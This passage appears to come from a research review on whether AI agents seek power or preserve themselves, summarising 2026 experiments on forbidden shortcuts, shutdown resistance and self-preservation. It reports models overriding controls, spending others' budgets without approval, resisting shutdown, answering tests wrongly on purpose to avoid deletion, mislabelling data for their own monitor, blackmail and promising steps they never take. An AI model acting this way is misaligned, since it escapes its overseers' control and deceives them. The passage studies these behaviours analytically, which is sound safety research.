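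A third possibility is that models imitate people. University of California researchers found that models sometimes protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported that this may reflect patterns in human data, since people protect those they care about. Training can also leave a model with habits that serve no purpose in a new setting, as with the model that fetched a key when there was no door to unlock.

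Few experiments exclude all of these. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It assessed whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole of that property, and produced results that would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last criterion. The review rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability.

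### Useful and useless shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed their tests to separate these explanations. An agent works at a computer terminal on an ordinary office task, with documents, logs and tools to explore. There is a permitted way to do the task, and also a shortcut that the prompt never mentions. The seven tasks are:

- checking a ledger
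- keeping a cloud service within its budget
- submitting a computing job before a deadline
- rolling out new software around a maintenance period
- saving a model's training progress before a cost limit ends the run
- finishing an analysis before the machine it runs on goes out of service
- answering support tickets and handing over to the next shift.

The shortcuts involve using other people's money or computing allowances, overriding maintenance or shutdown controls, or leaving hidden notes for later sessions. Some of these are standard examples of instrumental goals, and others are ordinary rule-breaking included for comparison. A program checks the state of the computer afterwards, so the score does not depend on the reasons a model gives.

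The researchers tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one each from four Chinese developers. Each model attempted all seven tasks three times under each of eight conditions, making 168 runs per model and 1,680 in total. The table gives the number of runs in which a model took the shortcut. The paper reports the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other counts are derived from the differences it gives and the overall total.

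| Condition | Shortcut taken, out of 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, permitted route open | 4 |
| Baseline, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Baseline, but the task is critical | 4 |
| Critical task, with existential language added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, permitted route blocked | 37 |

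Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 66.3 per cent of these cases, each taking it in about 17 per cent of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three tasks produced 84.9 per cent of the cases: the cloud budget, the software rollout and the machine about to go out of service. The overall rate includes runs in which the shortcut broke no rule. Where the rules clearly forbade it and the permitted route was open, models took it in 17 of 840 runs, or 2 per cent.

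The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts bears most directly on rationality. An instrumentally rational agent should stop taking a shortcut that no longer helps, while an agent acting from habit or playing a rebellious character would have less reason to stop. Both conditions permitted the shortcut, so obedience cannot explain a difference between them. When the shortcut stopped being useful, shortcut use fell from 17 cases to 1, a drop of 7.6 percentage points.

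Blocking the permitted route had an even larger effect, raising the rate by 15.7 points, from 4 runs to 37. Models were no more likely to take the shortcut when the prompt called the task critical, but this doesn't establish that they ignore stakes. The permitted route was open in those runs, and models almost always succeed when it is, so a rational agent would not need the shortcut however much the task mattered. Combining a critical task with a blocked route would better test whether stakes matter.

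The researchers reviewed the 86 cases with help from three language models and confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 of them. The other three looked like errors by the detection program. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the permitted route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the relevant rule. Ignorance of the rules therefore does not explain most cases, although an agent may open a document without understanding it.

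The prominence of the rules still mattered. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the permitted route was blocked. A reminder to report obstacles cut this to 4 of 18, as did stating the specific rule in the prompt or providing an approved way to report that the task could not be finished.

Even with the route blocked, models declined the shortcut or failed to use it in 173 of 210 runs. In one cloud-budget run, GPT-5.5 was still 500 credits short after trying everything it was allowed to do. It reported the gap and said that a transfer from another team would need the finance department's approval. In the same position, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, transferred the credits and noted that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 had evidently worked out what the transfer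 would do, so its refusal shows restraint rather than a failure to see the opportunity. This restraint would lower its goal-directedness score if the score were based only on finishing the task.

The experiment gives good evidence that some models choose forbidden means because those means help with an assigned task. It gives much less evidence for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with many different final goals to favor the same means. The researchers found no coherent plan against users' interests in the runs they examined.

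### Finishing the task or staying on

The best-known shutdown experiment does not separate these explanations as well. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research reported it in 2025 and published a journal version in 2026. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

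*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when it was also told to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 per cent when it was told that the instruction took priority over any other.

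Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models did not know which instruction took priority. In their version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro went directly to the step that would shut it down in 7 per cent of runs. When they told it in advance to allow shutdown, this rose to 84 per cent. When they also made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, and explained how to do so, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It complied even when told that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini.

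In another version of the test, the shutdown request came at the end, after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time. A model with survival as a goal in itself would have had as much reason to resist then as before.

Schlatter's team replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive, and agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task. But the team's explicit instructions had not stopped every model. They added that there are so many possible prompts that one can nearly always find one that removes a given behaviour. Success with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with others.

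The reinterpretation weakens the case for a survival drive more than the case for instrumental reasoning. In Bostrom's argument, an agent avoids shutdown because it still has something to do. Models that resist while the maths is unfinished and comply once it is done fit that pattern. Ambiguity can explain why the models put finishing the maths first, and they may have resisted shutdown because they had to stay on to finish it. Some researchers find the result reassuring, since people who can set a model's goal in a prompt can also set limits there. Others reply that a system which works out in each new task that staying on is useful would be nearly as dangerous as one that always wanted to survive.

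Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will too. But he considers this weak evidence that future models would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The maths experiment involved no serious harm and only one kind of task. Most models did not resist much, but Grok 4 did. Clearer instructions removed the resistance in the Google DeepMind follow-up.

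Thorstad adds that a preference for carrying on can depend on whether anyone has objected. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. An AI system may also learn from a request to stop that something is wrong, which would give it a new reason to stop if it cares about people. This reply depends on the system caring, which the experiments do not establish. Thorstad's narrower point is still sound, because a model's resistance to being stopped during a maths problem is weak evidence of what it would do if it understood that carrying on would kill people.

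### Doubt about the request, and concern for oneself

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded programming sessions. The seven models tested could check whether a request carried a trusted operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent in sessions recorded from real developers.

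In earlier runs without the signature check, most models complied less often. On the second set of tasks, the failure rate without the check was 23 per cent rather than zero for Anthropic's Fable 5, and 47.5 per cent rather than 11.7 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Some apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who is asking. Such doubt can be sensible, since a high rate of compliance can mean that a model is easy to fool. When the team hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read during their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

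Some agents carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine, so doubt does not explain every case. Many wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that came from the prompt. They also tested only whether agents obeyed a request, not whether agents would try to prevent one.

Zhang and colleagues tested agents for self-preservation in 142 scenarios, published in November 2026. In each, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision that affects the agent itself, such as giving up access to a system or handing its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of episodes. The category is broad and includes hesitating before complying. It also includes returning the decision to the person who delegated it, which is often reasonable and accounted for 43 per cent of the cases involving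 Claude Haiku 5.5. The 26.4 per cent figure is therefore not comparable with the 5.1 per cent in *Instrumental Choices*.

More informative are pairs of scenarios that differ only in what is at stake:

| Behaviour | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a knowledge test wrongly on purpose | 24% when a high score leads to the agent's replacement and deletion | 5% when the score has no such consequence |
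| Mislabels deceptive examples used to train a monitor | 21% when it will monitor the agent itself | 7% when it will monitor another agent or a person |
| Resists deleting itself and its memory | 54% when the memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes | 10% when it does not |
| Resists a cost cut | 51% when it would remove the agent | 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool |

In the first two rows, agents behaved worse when they themselves stood to lose, which is harder to explain as a wish to finish the assigned task. In the last two rows, agents also resisted to protect people's data or to keep a tool that wasn't part of them, so simply counting how often agents resist can mislead.

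Models that know they are in a test may be role-playing, acting out what they think the scenario calls for. Of the three models whose reasoning the team had saved, two called almost every episode a test and still showed self-preservation. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68 to 60 per cent. Zhang and colleagues infer that awareness of the test was not the main cause, but these results do not rule out role-play.

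### Whether reinforcement learning increases the behaviour

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, so it might teach the model to value whatever helps it get them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies saved at different points in training. The model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between pairs of answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

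The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 written scenarios, on topics such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and deceiving people. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a case of it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check. The fourth column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Stage of training | Cases found by GPT-4o | Agreement between the judges | Responses GPT-4o did not flag |
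|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| After preferences | 38.2% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell to less than half its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, tested only at the beginning and end, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct maths and code give a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. Harmful wording in some scenarios did not explain the trend.

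Gemini, the second judge, offers less support than the agreement figures suggest. If Gemini had flagged nothing, the two judges would have agreed on exactly the responses that GPT-4o did not flag. The third and fourth columns are almost identical, so Gemini probably flagged hardly any responses at any stage. The average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score at the first and last stages, as it would if Gemini had scored every response zero. If so, agreement was highest for the final model because GPT-4o flagged the fewest responses there. The evidence for the rise and fall comes from one judge, and people would need to label a sample of the responses to confirm it.

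The scenarios also measure what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents' words matched their actions in only 43 per cent of episodes with self-preservation, and in 35 per cent the agent promised to take the required step but never did. A model could learn to express less instrumental reasoning without becoming less inclined to act on it. The OLMo-3 results are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always increases such reasoning, but they are weak evidence that it makes models safer, particularly since its effect may differ when rewards come from long tasks in which resources and continued operation help.

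### Capability, usefulness and training

The evidence is mixed on whether power-seeking increases with rationality. If it did, the most capable models should show it most. In the maths experiment, the three most capable models resisted most. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) found that versions of Qwen models that reason before answering scored 18 to 33 per cent higher on a set of "misaligned motives", which includes self-preservation and power-seeking. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 showed self-preservation in 61 per cent of episodes, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 64 per cent, and its newer Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent.

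How useful the behaviour is to the model has a more consistent effect. Besides the results with blocked routes and useless shortcuts, *AM-Bench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1 per cent of runs when it faced both a threat and an opportunity to act on it, compared with about 35 per cent when either was missing. When Zhang and colleagues threatened agents with restrictions instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome people wanted fell from 24 to 12 per cent. The rate fell by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

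Training can also change the behaviour directly. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes how Anthropic trained Claude on explanations of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one test, and more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original version. Other kinds of misbehaviour still appeared in later tests, so the training may have affected some situations more than others.

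These comparisons cannot fully separate capability from training, because developers change both from one model to the next. They do show that a model can be rational enough to find and use a forbidden shortcut, yet not use it. A low rate of shortcut use therefore doesn't indicate that a model lacks the necessary rationality. Poor training may contribute to a high rate as much as good reasoning does.

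### From short tests to long tasks

A model that takes no shortcuts in a short test may still take one in a long project. Claude Opus 4.6 took none in 168 runs, but a model with a true rate of 1.8 per cent would get the same result about one time in twenty. Over a project with 50 opportunities, such a model would have a 60 per cent chance of taking at least one shortcut. When routes were blocked, the average rate was 17.6 per cent, and at that rate five opportunities would give a 62 per cent chance. These figures assume that the opportunities are independent. The risk would be lower if a model reliably refused a certain kind of shortcut, and higher if it kept using a shortcut after finding it.

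An agent's behavior may also change during a long task. Chen and colleagues report that software that shortens an agent's records to save memory can delete the agent's safety rules, because nothing in the work refers to them until the agent is about to break one. They also describe a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for very long periods. Most runs with capable models make a profit, but every model has some runs in which it suddenly starts failing at the task and rarely recovers. Such failures, like the repetition and early stopping on PushBench, could make an agent break rules by accident, but they could also ruin a plan to gain power.

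Short tasks also give an agent little reason to seek power. Carlsmith's conditions include caring about outcomes far enough ahead to gain power and then use it, and an agent that only has to balance this month's cloud budget would gain nothing from controlling next year's. Researchers could test longer horizons by extending the comparison between useful and useless shortcuts over several weeks of simulated work. Early on, the agent could take computing resources that it does not yet need. In half of the runs, documents available from the start would show that the resources would help with a later stage of the project, and in the other half that they would not. If agents took the resources more often when they would help later, even when the benefit was weeks away, that would be evidence of instrumental planning over a long horizon.
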